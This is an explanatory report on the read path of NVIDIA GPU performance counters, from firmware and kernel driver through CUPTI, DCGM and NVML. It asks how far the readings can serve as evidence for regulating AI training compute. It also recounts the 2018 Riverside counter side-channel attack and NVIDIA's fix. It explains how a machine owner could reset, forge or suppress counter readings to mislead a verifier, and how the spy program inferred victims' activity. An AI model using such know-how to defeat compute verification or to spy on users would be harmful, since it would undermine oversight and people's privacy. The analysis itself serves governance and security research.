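# Driver and firmware control of GPU performance counters, and what the readings are worth as regulatory evidence

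## GPU performance counters and the software that controls them

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs thousands of arithmetic operations in parallel. Developers train and run most large AI models on GPUs. Each GPU contains performance counters, which are registers (small storage cells on the chip) that each count one kind of event, such as instructions executed or bytes moved. The chip's circuitry updates these counts as the chip works.

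That tally is useful to anyone who wants to know what an AI data centre has been doing, but nobody outside the data centre reads a counter directly. Software on the chip and on the host computer controls whether a counter runs, what it counts, when it resets to zero and who may see it. The number then passes through several more programs before it reaches a report. The owner, meaning whoever holds and administers the machine, controls most of that software. A verifier (a regulator, inspector or treaty partner who wants to know what the chip did) gets only what the owner's software passes on. The read path is all the hardware and software that a reading passes through between the counter and the verifier, and the reading can be no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy part of that path.

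### Profiling counters and management telemetry

NVIDIA, which designs most of the GPUs in AI data centres, offers two kinds of reading. Profiling counters give detailed readings, and developers configure and read them with a profiler, a tool that measures how a program uses the hardware. Management telemetry is coarser and doesn't require a profiler. NVIDIA's management library, NVML, reports this telemetry, such as power, temperature, clock speed and utilization. NVML also lists the processes running on the GPU and the memory each one holds. It comes with the driver, and NVIDIA's standard command-line monitor, nvidia-smi, is built on it.

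The term "utilization" shows how much the two kinds differ in detail. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t Struct Reference* (2025) defines NVML's figure as the percentage of time in the last sample period during which at least one kernel (a function that a program launches on the GPU) was executing. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second. The kernel's size does not affect the figure, so a trivial kernel that occupies just one of the 108 multiprocessors on NVIDIA's A100 chip, the repeated blocks of circuitry that do the computing, yields a utilization of 100% if it runs for the whole period.

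Readings built from profiling counters can distinguish that case from a chip working at full capacity. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, a chapter of the manual for its cluster-monitoring software DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager), defines "SM activity" as the fraction of time a multiprocessor had at least one group of threads active, averaged over all multiprocessors. For the trivial kernel on the A100, this is 1/108, just under 1%. DCGM also reports "tensor activity", the fraction of clock cycles in which the matrix-multiplication circuits, which do most of the arithmetic in modern AI, were busy. Because this is also an average, a tensor activity of 0.2 may mean that a fifth of the multiprocessors ran at full rate throughout, or that all of them did so for a fifth of the time. SM activity also includes time when threads are only waiting for data from memory.

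The two kinds also differ in overhead. A query to NVML needs no preparation. DCGM's counter metrics have low enough overhead to collect continuously, once a second by default and ten times a second at most. CUPTI, the CUDA Profiling Tools Interface, is a library for building profilers and has the highest overhead of the three. NVIDIA's *Usage*, a chapter of the CUPTI manual, explains that each CUPTI metric is a function of one or more raw counters, and that the hardware cannot always collect all the counters for a metric at once. The user therefore chooses metrics first, and CUPTI divides their counters among a series of passes. In kernel replay mode, CUPTI saves the state of memory, runs the kernel, then restores the state and runs the kernel again until every pass is complete. The results are wrong if the program behaves differently from one run to the next. These constraints are acceptable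 to a developer studying one kernel, but nobody would repeat a months-long training job several times to count its instructions. A record of a whole training run would therefore have to come from metrics that fit into a single pass or from continuous monitoring like DCGM's.

The remaining difference is who has access. Any user of a machine can ordinarily run nvidia-smi. By default, only administrators (users with full control of the host's operating system, called root on Linux) and users they have given access can read the profiling counters, according to NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, the help page for the error message that everyone else gets. NVIDIA introduced this restriction in 2019, after researchers had shown that the counters form a side channel, which is a by-product of a computation, such as its timing or event counts, from which someone can infer what was computed.

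On recent chips, the distinction between telemetry and performance counters is less clear. Since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, NVML has had an interface called GPM (GPU Performance Monitoring). NVIDIA's *GPM Functions* describes how a program takes two samples of the counters more than 100 milliseconds apart and NVML calculates metrics from them. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling* reference for DCGM programmers, DCGM now gets its own profiling metrics this way on Hopper and later chips, where the old limits on which metrics it could collect together no longer apply. GPM readings arrive through the telemetry library but come from performance counters, and their origin matters more when judging what they can show about a computation.

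In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) monitored 208 H100s at RWTH Aachen University for four weeks and compared each metric with the power the chips drew. The utilization figure from nvidia-smi had a correlation of 0.79 with power, and GPM's newer SM utilization metric had a correlation of 0.95. But the GPM values for two metrics differed from those of Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's detailed profiler, by about 28 and 9 percentage points on average. The differences arose because GPM averages over idle gaps between kernels, and does so in clock cycles, whose length changes with the chip's speed. Even a careful and honest operator who takes a metric at face value can therefore be off by 28 points. Correcting for both effects cut the differences to about 2 points and 1 point, but the correction has to work from finished metrics because GPM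 does not expose the raw counter values.

### The layers of the read path

Between the counter and the verifier there are five further layers.

| Layer | What it does | Who writes it | Who can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Performance counter | Counts events in hardware | NVIDIA, as part of the chip's design | Nobody, once the chip exists |
| 2. GSP firmware | Manages the chip from a processor on the GPU | NVIDIA, which signs it and keeps the source closed | NVIDIA; the owner chooses which release to install |
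| 3. Kernel driver | Carries requests and readings between GPU and host; enforces access rules | NVIDIA, which publishes the source of its open version | The owner |
| 4. User library (CUPTI, DCGM or NVML) | Turns counts into named metrics | NVIDIA | The owner |
| 5. Tool | Requests metrics, then displays or stores them | NVIDIA, other companies, researchers, the owner | The owner |
| 6. Report | Presents the stored readings to the verifier | The owner | The owner |

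The driver is the host computer's software that controls the GPU. Part of it runs inside the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system (not to be confused with the kernels that programs launch on a GPU), and the libraries in the fourth row run outside it. For most of the history of GPUs, the driver did nearly all the work of managing the chip. NVIDIA has since moved much of that work to a control processor on the GPU itself, the GPU System Processor (GSP), which runs NVIDIA-signed software called the GSP firmware. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, the firmware files come with the driver, and every chip that has a GSP uses them by default, starting with the Turing generation. NVIDIA made the change to improve performance, since a processor on the GPU can reach the chip's internals faster than the host can. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*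 quotes a note in which NVIDIA describes the result as one resource manager split into a host portion and a GSP portion.

The Linux kernel driver comes in a proprietary version and an open one. NVIDIA publishes the open version's source code with every release, under licences that allow anyone to modify it, and gives instructions for building and installing it. Chips of the Blackwell generation and later work only with the open version, which depends on the GSP. So on every Blackwell machine the owner is free to rewrite the driver, but only NVIDIA can write the firmware directly below it, close to the counter. On older chips with the proprietary driver, the owner can also turn the GSP firmware off, and the host then does the whole job as before.

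NVIDIA controls the first two layers, and the owner controls the rest. The driver's source is published, so any expert can examine what the standard driver does with a reading, but this does not show that a particular machine is running the standard driver. An owner who wanted to mislead a verifier could also leave the driver unchanged and falsify the readings in the layers above it, which are ordinary software except for the last, which is a document.

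### From tuning programs to counting operations

NVIDIA built these counters and their software to help developers make programs faster. The CUPTI manual presents metrics as a way to find bottlenecks, and DCGM's metrics help cluster operators find GPUs that are idle or badly used. The people who use these metrics want accurate numbers and usually run the machine themselves. If someone tuning a program misconfigures a counter, the harm is a slow program. NVIDIA had no reason to protect the counters from administrators, who were its customers.

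Some AI rules, including the EU AI Act, depend on how many floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) went into training a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had come with an independent technical way to check the figures developers report. Counters look like a natural way to check them. Ansari cites an analysis from the research organisation RAND, according to which the H100 already has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips, and designers could adapt them for governance.

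Ansari compares three designs for on-chip metering, of which adapting existing counters would be the cheapest. The others would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, or place a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure between the chip and the outside world. Ansari also judges the adapted counters the weakest against an adversary, because firmware interfaces can reach them and they were designed for debugging. That judgement is consistent with the table of layers above, since adding counting logic to the first row leaves the other five unchanged. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, accordingly look to dedicated hardware mechanisms to make reports of training compute verifiable.

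Converting even an untampered tensor activity reading into a FLOP total requires the clock speed and the number format, which also have to come from the owner's machine. In a demonstration in the DCGM manual, a test program multiplies matrices on an A100 and measures its own speed at about 253 trillion operations per second, while DCGM shows a tensor activity of about 0.93. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the chip's published peak for that number format as 312 trillion, and 93% of that would be 290 trillion. A clock running below its rated speed would explain a gap of this size, because tensor activity is a share of cycles and doesn't measure how many cycles there were.

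### Checking a tenant and checking an owner

How much the owner's control matters depends on who is checking whom. When a cloud provider checks a tenant, a customer who runs programs on the provider's machine without administering it, the provider is the owner. It controls the driver, libraries and tools, and the tenant cannot change how they treat a reading. But the tenant controls the program, so the provider can trust a reading and still misinterpret it. Ansari reports that classifiers using power, network and utilization data have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but on workloads that users were not trying to hide. Kimpson and colleagues cite newer work in which such classifiers lose accuracy once users disguise what they run.

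Two arrangements weaken the provider's position. A customer who rents a whole machine with administrator rights has the owner's control over the read path. Some NVIDIA GPUs also have a confidential mode, which NVIDIA calls CC-On, that shields a tenant's data from the machine's owner.

In the other case, an outside verifier checks the owner, who runs the software that produces the evidence. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log. They report no experiment to support this, but the host's ability to reset and suppress counters is hardly in doubt, since the driver routinely starts, stops and clears them. Kimpson and colleagues agree, writing that a verifier would need tamper-resistant read paths and attested monitoring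 firmware for this sort of telemetry, and that neither exists yet. An attestation is a statement, signed with a key built into the chip, that reports which firmware and settings the chip is running. Monfared and colleagues point out that the attestation tools now available do not reveal how anyone used the hardware.

Monfared and colleagues focus on the hardest version of this case, in which the verifier can trust neither the host nor the GPU. Their other settings assume a protected enclave on the host, a fully trustworthy host, or a host and GPU that both use NVIDIA's confidential computing. An ordinary data centre may differ from all of these, with a host that the owner can alter at will and GPU firmware that the owner cannot alter unless NVIDIA's signing is broken. A regulator in Washington or Brussels might trust NVIDIA's signature as coming from a neutral party, but a government negotiating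 a treaty with the United States might well see NVIDIA as belonging to the other side.

The two cases can occur together. The US reporting rules of 2023, since revoked, relied on cloud providers to identify and report large training runs by their customers. Such a provider has good reason to trust the readings it uses to check its customers, but the regulator cannot independently check the provider's report.

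## Setting up, running and reading a counter

Software must configure a performance counter before it can give a usable reading. To take one measurement, a tool such as Nsight Compute sends requests to the kernel driver. It opens a profiler object, passes a permission check, reserves the monitoring hardware, selects the events to count, supplies memory for the results, runs the counters, reads them and releases what it reserved. NVIDIA's published driver source shows the host's part of this sequence. For the part that runs in the GSP firmware, the source shows only what the driver sends and what it does with the reply.

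### Messages between the driver and the firmware

The kernel driver runs on the host's processor and the GSP firmware runs on the GPU. Neither can call the other's functions directly, so they exchange messages. The Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* describes how this works in Nouveau, an open-source driver for NVIDIA chips that is part of Linux. The driver places a request in a command queue. The firmware removes the request, carries it out and writes the result to a status queue.

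Each message has two headers and a payload. The outer header holds queueing information, the inner header identifies the function the firmware should run, and the payload carries that function's parameters. The two functions that matter most here are rm_alloc, which creates an object, and rm_control, which sends a command to an existing object. (RM stands for Resource Manager, NVIDIA's name for the core of its driver.) A message can fill at most 16 pages of memory, or 64 kilobytes with the usual page size. The driver splits anything longer into several messages and labels the later ones as continuations. Long replies come back in the same form.

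After sending a request, the driver can wait for the whole reply, wait for the reply and discard it, or carry on at once. Sometimes no reply comes. In *rpcRmApiFree_GSP*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, Tianxiang posted a log from a GTX 1650 in which the driver sent the firmware a request to free an object and timed out after four seconds. Such a timeout leaves the driver with no confirmation that the firmware has freed the object. A user could easily miss the error, since most of NVIDIA's sample programs still passed on that machine.

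According to the NVIDIA note that Phoronix quoted, Nouveau, a kernel driver that NVIDIA did not write, can load and use the same GSP firmware as NVIDIA's own driver. NVIDIA's signature on the firmware therefore identifies who made it but gives no assurance about the software that sends it commands.

### Opening a profiler and checking permission

A measurement begins when the tool has the driver create a profiler object. This object records one client (a program with an open connection to the driver) and the monitoring hardware that the client holds. NVIDIA's header file for profiler objects declares 28 commands, seven of them labelled "internal". Five of the seven duplicate commands that tools can send, such as the one for allocating a results stream, because the work is split between the host and the chip. When the tool sends the public command, the kernel driver does the host's share and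 then issues the internal command for the chip's share. If the GSP is in use, the internal command goes to the firmware.

The driver checks permission while it creates the object. The function QueryCapabilities returns yes or no and fills in three flags, which record whether the client may profile memory, profile as an administrator, and profile the whole device. Root always passes, according to NVIDIA's help page.

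The host has to perform this check, because user accounts exist only in its operating system and the firmware has no access to them. One of the internal commands initialises permissions, evidently so that the driver can pass the flags to the firmware. Any check in the firmware would then depend on the flags the driver supplied. The restriction that NVIDIA introduced in 2019 therefore depends on the kernel driver. It can keep ordinary users away from the counters on a machine whose owner runs the standard driver, but signed firmware does not prevent the owner from removing it.

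### Reserving the hardware and choosing events

The monitoring hardware has several units, and the header has separate reservation commands for an older chip-wide monitor, for the counters inside the multiprocessors, and for a sampler that periodically records which instruction the running threads have reached. A tool reserves the units it needs, then uses a "bind" command to attach them to its profiler object. The kernel driver tracks which client requested which units. For the chip-wide monitor and for binding, it also issues an internal command, so when the GSP is in use, the firmware determines the outcome of the request.

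The tool chooses what each counter counts by setting configuration registers through the driver. It sends the driver a list of register operations, each a read or a write at a given address. The driver allows only operations on registers that user programs may access, which it records in a map with one bit for each 32-bit register. When the GSP is in use, the firmware most likely carries out the permitted operations.

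None of these commands refers to an event by name. The driver handles addresses and values, and a user library such as CUPTI determines which value makes a counter count, for example, executed instructions. An expert who read every line of the published driver could confirm that it passes register operations on faithfully, but would still need the library to find out what a counter had counted. The choice of event therefore comes from layers 4 and 5 of the read path, which the owner controls, even when signed firmware performs the write.

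On some machines, gVisor, a sandbox from Google, sits between a customer's program and the host's kernel and handles the program's requests itself. luiscape (2026), in *Adds device, ioctls, and new CapProfiling capability*, proposed changes that would let Nsight tools work inside it. For one of the commands that carry register operations, the list of operations is in the application's memory, where the host's driver could not use it directly. gVisor would copy the list into its own memory, forward it to the driver and copy the results back to the application. The tool would then receive those results only through gVisor, so a verifier relying on them would have to trust gVisor as well as the driver.

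### Streaming, reading and releasing

A tool can read a counter through a register operation once the work is finished. For a longer measurement, the hardware can instead stream records into memory as it runs. NVIDIA's kernel driver code for streaming (NVIDIA, 2023) requires the caller to supply two buffers, one for the records and one for the number of unread bytes.

The driver creates a separate address space for the streaming hardware, a private map from the addresses the hardware uses to real locations in memory. It enters both buffers in this map and makes the byte count readable from the host's processor. The driver rejects requests for more than 4 gigabytes across the two buffers, as well as attempts to set up a stream that is already active. Once the stream is running, the hardware writes records to the buffer without involving the kernel driver each time.

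The buffers may be in the host's memory, where the host's software controls the records. The firmware's signature does not ensure that the records stay accurate once they are there. A verifier would have to trust the tool, the operating system and everything that runs on it with administrator rights.

The same source file contains branches for when the code runs on the GSP itself, so NVIDIA evidently builds the host driver and the firmware partly from shared code. Outsiders can therefore get some idea of what the closed firmware does in this step, but they cannot confirm that any given firmware release matches the published file.

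While the counters run, the tool empties the buffer and sends the driver a command that updates the read position, which shows how much space is free again. Developers who use CUPTI see little of this because the library produces the driver requests for them. They call the functions listed in NVIDIA's *5.10. CUPTI Profiling API* to begin a session, begin a pass and prepare a "counter data image", the structure in which CUPTI stores the results.

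To finish, the tool frees the stream, unbinds and releases the hardware, and closes the profiler object. The driver then removes both buffers from its map, sets the stream's recorded size to zero and marks the stream as invalid. The function that does this logs a message only if something goes wrong, and it keeps no copy of the results or record of the measurement. Anyone who later wants to know whether a tool ran these counters, or what they showed, has to rely on what the tool saved.

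### One client at a time

Some monitoring hardware can serve only one client, and the driver uses reservations to prevent two tools from reconfiguring the same counters. Under the rules in NVIDIA's header for an older class of profiler object, a client may reserve the monitor for the whole GPU or for one hardware context, which is the state the GPU keeps for a particular program's work. A whole-GPU reservation blocks every other client. Reservations for different contexts can coexist, but each blocks another client's request for the whole GPU and any second request for the same context.

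Every refusal under these rules returns the same error code, "state in use". The code does not show which client holds the hardware or for how long. A client can release only its own reservation, so these commands do not let an administrator take the monitor from another program without stopping that program.

In *NCU can not profile in L20*, a 2026 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, user 2205151451 reported this error on a shared production server with L20 GPUs. Nsight Compute connected to a test program, then failed with a message that a driver resource was unavailable. The user was running the tool as root, and the test program worked normally without the profiler. Deleting the profiler's lock files did not help. NVIDIA's support staff suspected a service that was sharing the machine's other GPU between programs, but the failure continued when the user restricted the test to the first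 GPU.

The kernel log showed that the driver's internal command to allocate a results stream had returned "state in use". The conflict thus appeared when the tool requested a stream, so commands without "reserve" in their names can also require exclusive use. The log also contained an error from the driver's message-passing code, which suggests that the GSP was in use and that the firmware rejected the command.

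The same Nsight Compute command succeeded once the user stopped three of the host's own GPU monitoring services, which had been holding the counters. Root access satisfied the permission check but could not free hardware that another client was using.

An inspector who brought a profiler to a data centre could run into the same refusal because of routine monitoring. Nsight Compute's message warns of clashes with DCGM, which many clusters run continuously. The owner would have to find and stop the monitoring service, which would also interrupt its record. The inspector could not tell from the error code alone whether the conflict was innocent. However, the L20 is an Ada chip, and DCGM uses GPM instead on Hopper and later chips, so the thread is weak evidence about how often a profiler would be refused on an H100.

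### Power-saving features that a profiler can lock

GPUs save energy by shutting down idle circuits. Clock gating stops a circuit's clock signal, and power gating cuts its power supply. Both can disturb a measurement, because a counter cannot count without a clock signal, and a circuit that has just been turned back on may run differently from one that was already active. A profiler can therefore request that the driver hold these features in a fixed state during measurement.

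The header for the current profiler class, also from NVIDIA, lists six features that a client can control:

- clock gating of the whole graphics and compute engine
- clock gating of smaller blocks
- a further "second-level" form of clock gating
- power gating of the engine
- a slowdown that applies when the multiprocessors are idle
- a feature that the header calls VAT and does not explain

For each feature, the client asks the driver to enable it, disable it or leave it unchanged. If another client has locked any feature in the request to a conflicting state, the driver changes none of them. The driver counts how many profilers rely on each setting, so that several can share it, and keeps the feature locked until they have all released it or closed their profiler objects.

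The lock does not prevent all interference. According to the header, the driver counts only requests that profilers make through this command, and other control commands, or the Resource Manager itself, may change the same features and interfere with what the profiler requested. NVIDIA's older header contains a nearly identical warning. Because part of the Resource Manager now runs on the GSP, an interfering change could come from the firmware as well as from the kernel driver.

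A tool can also overlook a failed request to change the power-saving features. If the parameters are valid, the command always returns "OK", even when the driver rejects the change, and the actual result is in a separate status field. A tool that checked only the return value would measure with those features in an unknown state, so two measurements of the same program could disagree even if nobody had tampered with a counter.

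Locking the features puts the GPU in a state that it would not be in during ordinary work. The profiler header also has a command that disables "dynamic MMA boost". MMA usually stands for matrix multiply-accumulate, the main operation in AI training, so judging by its name, this feature adjusts how fast the chip does that arithmetic. A fixed state helps a developer compare two versions of a program, but a verifier who wanted to compare a profiler's reading with the chip's normal power draw would need to know which features the profiler had locked.

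### Open and proprietary kernel modules

How much of this sequence runs on signed firmware depends on which version of the kernel driver the owner has installed and how they have configured it. Linux loads the driver as a set of kernel modules, so the two versions are usually called the "open kernel modules" and the "proprietary kernel modules". According to NVIDIA's current documentation, both are built from the same underlying source code. The installer chooses the open modules unless the user overrides it, and a machine can run only one version at a time. CUPTI, NVML and the other libraries above the kernel are identical with both.

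The open modules depend on the GSP, so they reject any chip that lacks one, as the error message in the forum thread *GT 1030 not supported by the 580 kernel driver* shows. Users of these modules also cannot turn the GSP firmware off. Tianxiang tried the documented setting for doing so, found the firmware still running, and learned from a forum reply that the setting works only with the proprietary modules.

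Owners who use the proprietary modules can have ordinary reasons to turn the GSP firmware off. In *Driver 580 GSP firmware crash (Xid 120/154) on RTX 3070 Mobile*, a user found that both versions of driver release 580 locked up a laptop's GPU when a monitor was connected by HDMI, while the proprietary version of release 535 worked with the firmware off. A verifier who found the GSP firmware off on an older machine could not conclude much from that alone.

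| | Open modules | Proprietary modules, GSP on | Proprietary modules, GSP off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU generations | Turing and later | Turing to Hopper | Some chips from Turing to Hopper |
| Checks the user's permission | Kernel driver | Kernel driver | Kernel driver |
| Controls the monitoring hardware | Signed GSP firmware | Signed GSP firmware | Kernel driver |
| Source code of the kernel driver | Published | Closed | Closed |
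| NVIDIA's confidential mode | On GPUs that have it | Not available | Not available |

File sizes give a rough idea of how much work has moved out of the host driver. The personal blog threedots.ovh measured the core of the proprietary driver at 44 megabytes and the core of the open driver at 6.3 megabytes. This comparison exaggerates the change, because the proprietary file also contains firmware for other processors on the GPU and must contain the code for running chips without the GSP.

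The right-hand column of the table is the worst of the three for a verifier, because the host can reach the counters without going through signed firmware, and outside experts cannot read the driver that does the firmware's job. The open modules are easier to inspect and change, but even an owner who rewrites them has to go through NVIDIA's firmware to reach the monitoring hardware.

The weakest configuration is disappearing because Blackwell and later chips cannot use it. NVIDIA warned of such a change in *Unix graphics feature deprecation schedule* while preparing driver release 560.

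An administrator can easily check which configuration a machine has. The command `nvidia-smi -q` prints the GSP firmware's version number, or "N/A" if the firmware is off, and the kernel module's licence field is "Dual MIT/GPL" for the open version and "NVIDIA" for the proprietary one. But the owner can replace the software that reports these values, so a verifier who doubts the owner's counter readings has the same reason to doubt them, and would need an attestation to confirm the configuration.

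## The 2018 side-channel attack and Nvidia's 2019 restriction

Until 2019, an ordinary user of a machine with an NVIDIA GPU could run a profiler without an administrator's help. NVIDIA changed this after four researchers at the University of California, Riverside, showed that one program could use the counters to spy on another. They presented the attacks at the computer security conference CCS in Toronto in October 2018 (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, *Rendered Insecure*).

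The spy in the 2018 attack is a program with an ordinary user's permissions that shares a GPU with the victim, the program it monitors. On a desktop computer, the spy might be hidden in a downloaded app and the victim might be a web browser, which uses the GPU to draw pages. In a data centre, both might be programs written in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on GPUs.

### Why a shared GPU leaks

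Even before 2019, an ordinary program could read the counts only for its own kernels, so the spy program never saw the victim's. But two programs on the same GPU share caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data), connections to main memory and arithmetic units, so each affects how the other runs.

The spy repeats the same small piece of work and reads its own counters after each run. If it had the GPU to itself, the counts would barely change between runs. When the victim loads data into a shared cache, that data pushes out some of the spy's, and the spy's next run records more cache misses, which are failed attempts to find data in the cache. The spy's counts therefore rise and fall with the victim's activity.

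This trace contains none of the victim's data, so the researchers recorded many traces of known activities, reduced each to a few dozen statistics and trained a classifier to identify the activity behind new traces. They used totals because the finer-grained cache attacks used on CPUs are very hard on a GPU, where thousands of threads run at once and a spy can hardly tell which thread caused a particular cache miss.

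The researchers examined two other sources of leakage. Any program can check how much GPU memory is free, and that amount changes whenever the victim allocates or releases memory. A program can also time its own operations, which take longer when another program competes for the same circuits. The researchers used timing mostly to work out how programs share the chip, and they reported no accuracy figure for a spy that relied on timing alone.

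### What the spy could learn

Naghibijouybari and colleagues confirmed the leaks on GPUs from three generations but reported results for only one, a GeForce GTX 745 desktop card. The table shows their best classifiers' results. Precision here means the share of a classifier's answers that were right, averaged over the possible answers.

| What the spy tried to learn | Source of the readings | Test | Result |
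|---|---|---|---|
| Which website the victim opened | Free memory | 200 sites, 10 visits each | 90.4% precision |
| Which website the victim opened | Performance counters | 200 sites, 10 visits each | 93.0% precision |
| What the victim did on a site | Free memory | Facebook and Bank of America | 94.8% precision |
| Time between keystrokes | Free memory | 250 key presses | Average error under 0.1% |
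| Size of a neural network's input layer | Performance counters | 64 to 65,536 neurons, 10 runs per size | 88.6% precision |

For the website test, the spy program ran in the background while a browser loaded the front pages of the 200 most popular sites. Pages differ in the number and size of the objects on them, so each leaves its own pattern. A random guess would have a 1 in 200 chance of being right.

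The two sources differed more under Chrome's default settings at the time, under which the main processor turned most pages into pixels and the GPU only assembled the finished pieces. The free-memory method's precision fell to 59%. The counter method still reached about 91%, because the GPU had to fetch the finished pieces from memory, which still disturbed the spy's cache.

These figures come from favourable conditions. The classifier had already seen examples of every site in the test, whereas a real user might visit any of millions of others. The free-memory method also depended on the size of the browser window. In 2018, a classifier trained on full-screen pages was still 82% accurate in a somewhat smaller window and 63% accurate in an even smaller one. In *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs*, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2019) reported that precision fell below 10% when they changed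 the window size, but did not explain the difference from their earlier result. When the spy first estimated the window size and then used a classifier trained for that size, precision returned to between 92% and 94% across seven sizes, though for 100 sites rather than 200.

The keystroke test measured free GPU memory instead of reading performance counters. When a user types a character into a password box, the browser sends a new image of the box to the GPU, which changes the amount of free memory. The spy timed these changes, and the researchers compared the times with the browser's record of the key presses. After they corrected for a constant delay, the timing errors had a standard deviation of about 6 milliseconds.

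The Riverside researchers recovered the number of characters in a user's password and the time between keystrokes. Earlier research had shown that such intervals help an attacker guess what someone typed, but the Riverside team did not use them to guess passwords. *New attacks on graphics processors endanger user privacy* (Ober, 2018), the university's press release, overstated the result by saying that the researchers had extracted user passwords.

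The neural network test is the most relevant to AI governance. The victim was a small program, from a standard benchmark set, that trains a network by back-propagation, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights. The researchers varied the number of neurons in the input layer, and the spy program had to identify that number from its own counters. They did not state how many sizes they tried, so it is hard to know how far the 88.6% accuracy exceeds guessing. The attack also revealed nothing about the network's other layers, its weights or its training data. In 2019, the researchers described the attack as a proof of concept.

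The test also assumed that the spy was already on the victim's GPU and that the two could run at the same time, which NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service allows. In their follow-up, Naghibijouybari and colleagues studied GPUs that run programs in turns instead. The spy's counters still varied with the victim's network, because the spy began each turn with caches that the victim had just been using. The researchers gave no accuracy figure for this arrangement. Neither version would work against a company that trains a model on GPUs it doesn't share, because the spy could not run on them.

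### NVIDIA's notice and the fixed drivers

The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA before publishing. They understood that NVIDIA would release a patch letting administrators block ordinary users from reading the counters.

On 9 November 2018, NVIDIA (2018) issued a notice in which it promised a new driver and rated the problem as low severity. Four days later, the problem appeared in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2018-6260. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry, *CVE-2018-6260 Detail* (2018), links to NVIDIA's November notice (number 4738) and the bulletin that followed (number 4772).

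That bulletin, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2019), published on 22 February 2019, listed the corrected drivers. For GeForce cards these were version 419.17 on Windows and 418.43 on Linux, and NVIDIA also corrected several older series. Of the eight vulnerabilities in the bulletin, seven were in the Windows driver, and most of those could give an attacker greater control of the machine. The counter leak had the lowest score of the eight and was the only one that affected Linux.

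Installing NVIDIA's February drivers did not by itself stop the leak, because they left the counters open until an administrator restricted access. NVIDIA warned that this vulnerability required further action after the update. The release notes for driver 419.17, quoted in the forum post *Latest Nvidia Drivers Patch Security Vulnerabilities*, told administrators to use a new page in NVIDIA's control panel to disable access for anyone who did not need the developer tools. On Linux, the package notes on Launchpad (2019), Ubuntu's software-tracking site, describe a new setting "to allow restricting" profiling.

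NVIDIA made the restriction the default soon afterwards. Its notes for 418 U3, a later Windows release in the same series, list a changed default on the new control panel page. On Linux, a user with version 418.56 was already having trouble accessing the counters, and *Chapter 9. Known Issues* in NVIDIA's documentation for version 435.17 describes root-only access as the default.

NVIDIA's current help page lists 419.17 and 418.43 as the first driver versions in which the restriction can affect a tool. In February 2019, however, whether ordinary users could read the counters under those drivers depended on what the administrator had done, so the driver version alone does not prove that an old machine was restricted.

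### Why the severity scores differ

NVIDIA gave the vulnerability a severity of 2.2 out of 10, while NVD gave it 5.5. Both used version 3.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates a score from a few judgements about an attack. They agreed that the attacker needs local access to the machine and an ordinary user's privileges. CERT.dk's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018), a Danish copy of the catalogue entry, lists all of NVD's judgements, three of which differ from NVIDIA's.

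| Judgement | NVIDIA | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the attack | High | Low |
| Does another user have to do something first? | Yes | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | Low | High |

For a vulnerability of this type, the score is the sum of an impact figure and an exploitability figure, rounded up to the next tenth. CVSS assigns a fixed weight to each judgement:

- Impact is 6.42 multiplied by the weight for confidentiality, which is 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one.
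- Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 (local access) × 0.62 (ordinary privileges), multiplied by the weights for complexity (0.44 if high, 0.77 if low) and for another user's involvement (0.62 if necessary, 0.85 if not).

NVIDIA's judgements give 1.41 + 0.76, or about 2.17, which rounds up to 2.2 under the standard. NVD's give 3.60 + 1.83, or about 5.43, which rounds up to 5.5. The judgement about confidentiality accounts for about two thirds of the gap.

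Neither body published its reasons, but the experiments support NVIDIA on that point. CVSS rates a loss of confidentiality as high only when the attacker obtains everything in the affected component, or something whose disclosure does serious direct harm. The spy used the counters to learn which of 200 sites a browser had opened, or how large one layer of a network was. The keystroke attack might have justified a higher rating, but it relied on readings of free memory, which CVE-2018-6260 does not cover.

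The wording of the catalogue entry may have contributed to NVD's score. According to the entry, which NVIDIA supplied, the vulnerability "may allow access to application data processed on the GPU". An analyst who had only that sentence could reasonably suppose that the spy read the data directly.

NVIDIA's complexity rating is also easy to defend, since the spy has to share a GPU with the victim at the right time and needs a classifier trained in advance. Whether the attack requires another user to do something depends on the setting. Somebody has to install the malicious app on a home computer, as NVIDIA assumed in its score, but an attacker on a shared server may already have an account, so NVD's rating fits better there.

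Administrators saw different severity scores for the counter leak depending on the source. Ubuntu's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018) lists 5.5. Naked Security, a news site run by the security company Sophos, reported 2.2 but called the leak perhaps the most interesting item in the bulletin.

### What the restriction closed and left open

With the restriction on, an ordinary user cannot collect the readings that the counter attacks need. According to NVIDIA's help page for Nsight Compute, a non-administrator who tries to profile a program gets only an error message. Both counter-based attacks in *Rendered Insecure* should therefore fail at the first step. The researchers did not test this; their 2019 article mentions NVIDIA's advisory, but its experiments used driver 384.11, which is older than the fix.

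NVIDIA's notice, the bulletin's entry for CVE-2018-6260 and the new setting deal only with performance counters, not with readings of free memory. The fix therefore did not address the attacks that relied on those readings: the keystroke test, which led the press release to mention passwords, the tracking of what a user did on a site, and one of the two methods of identifying websites.

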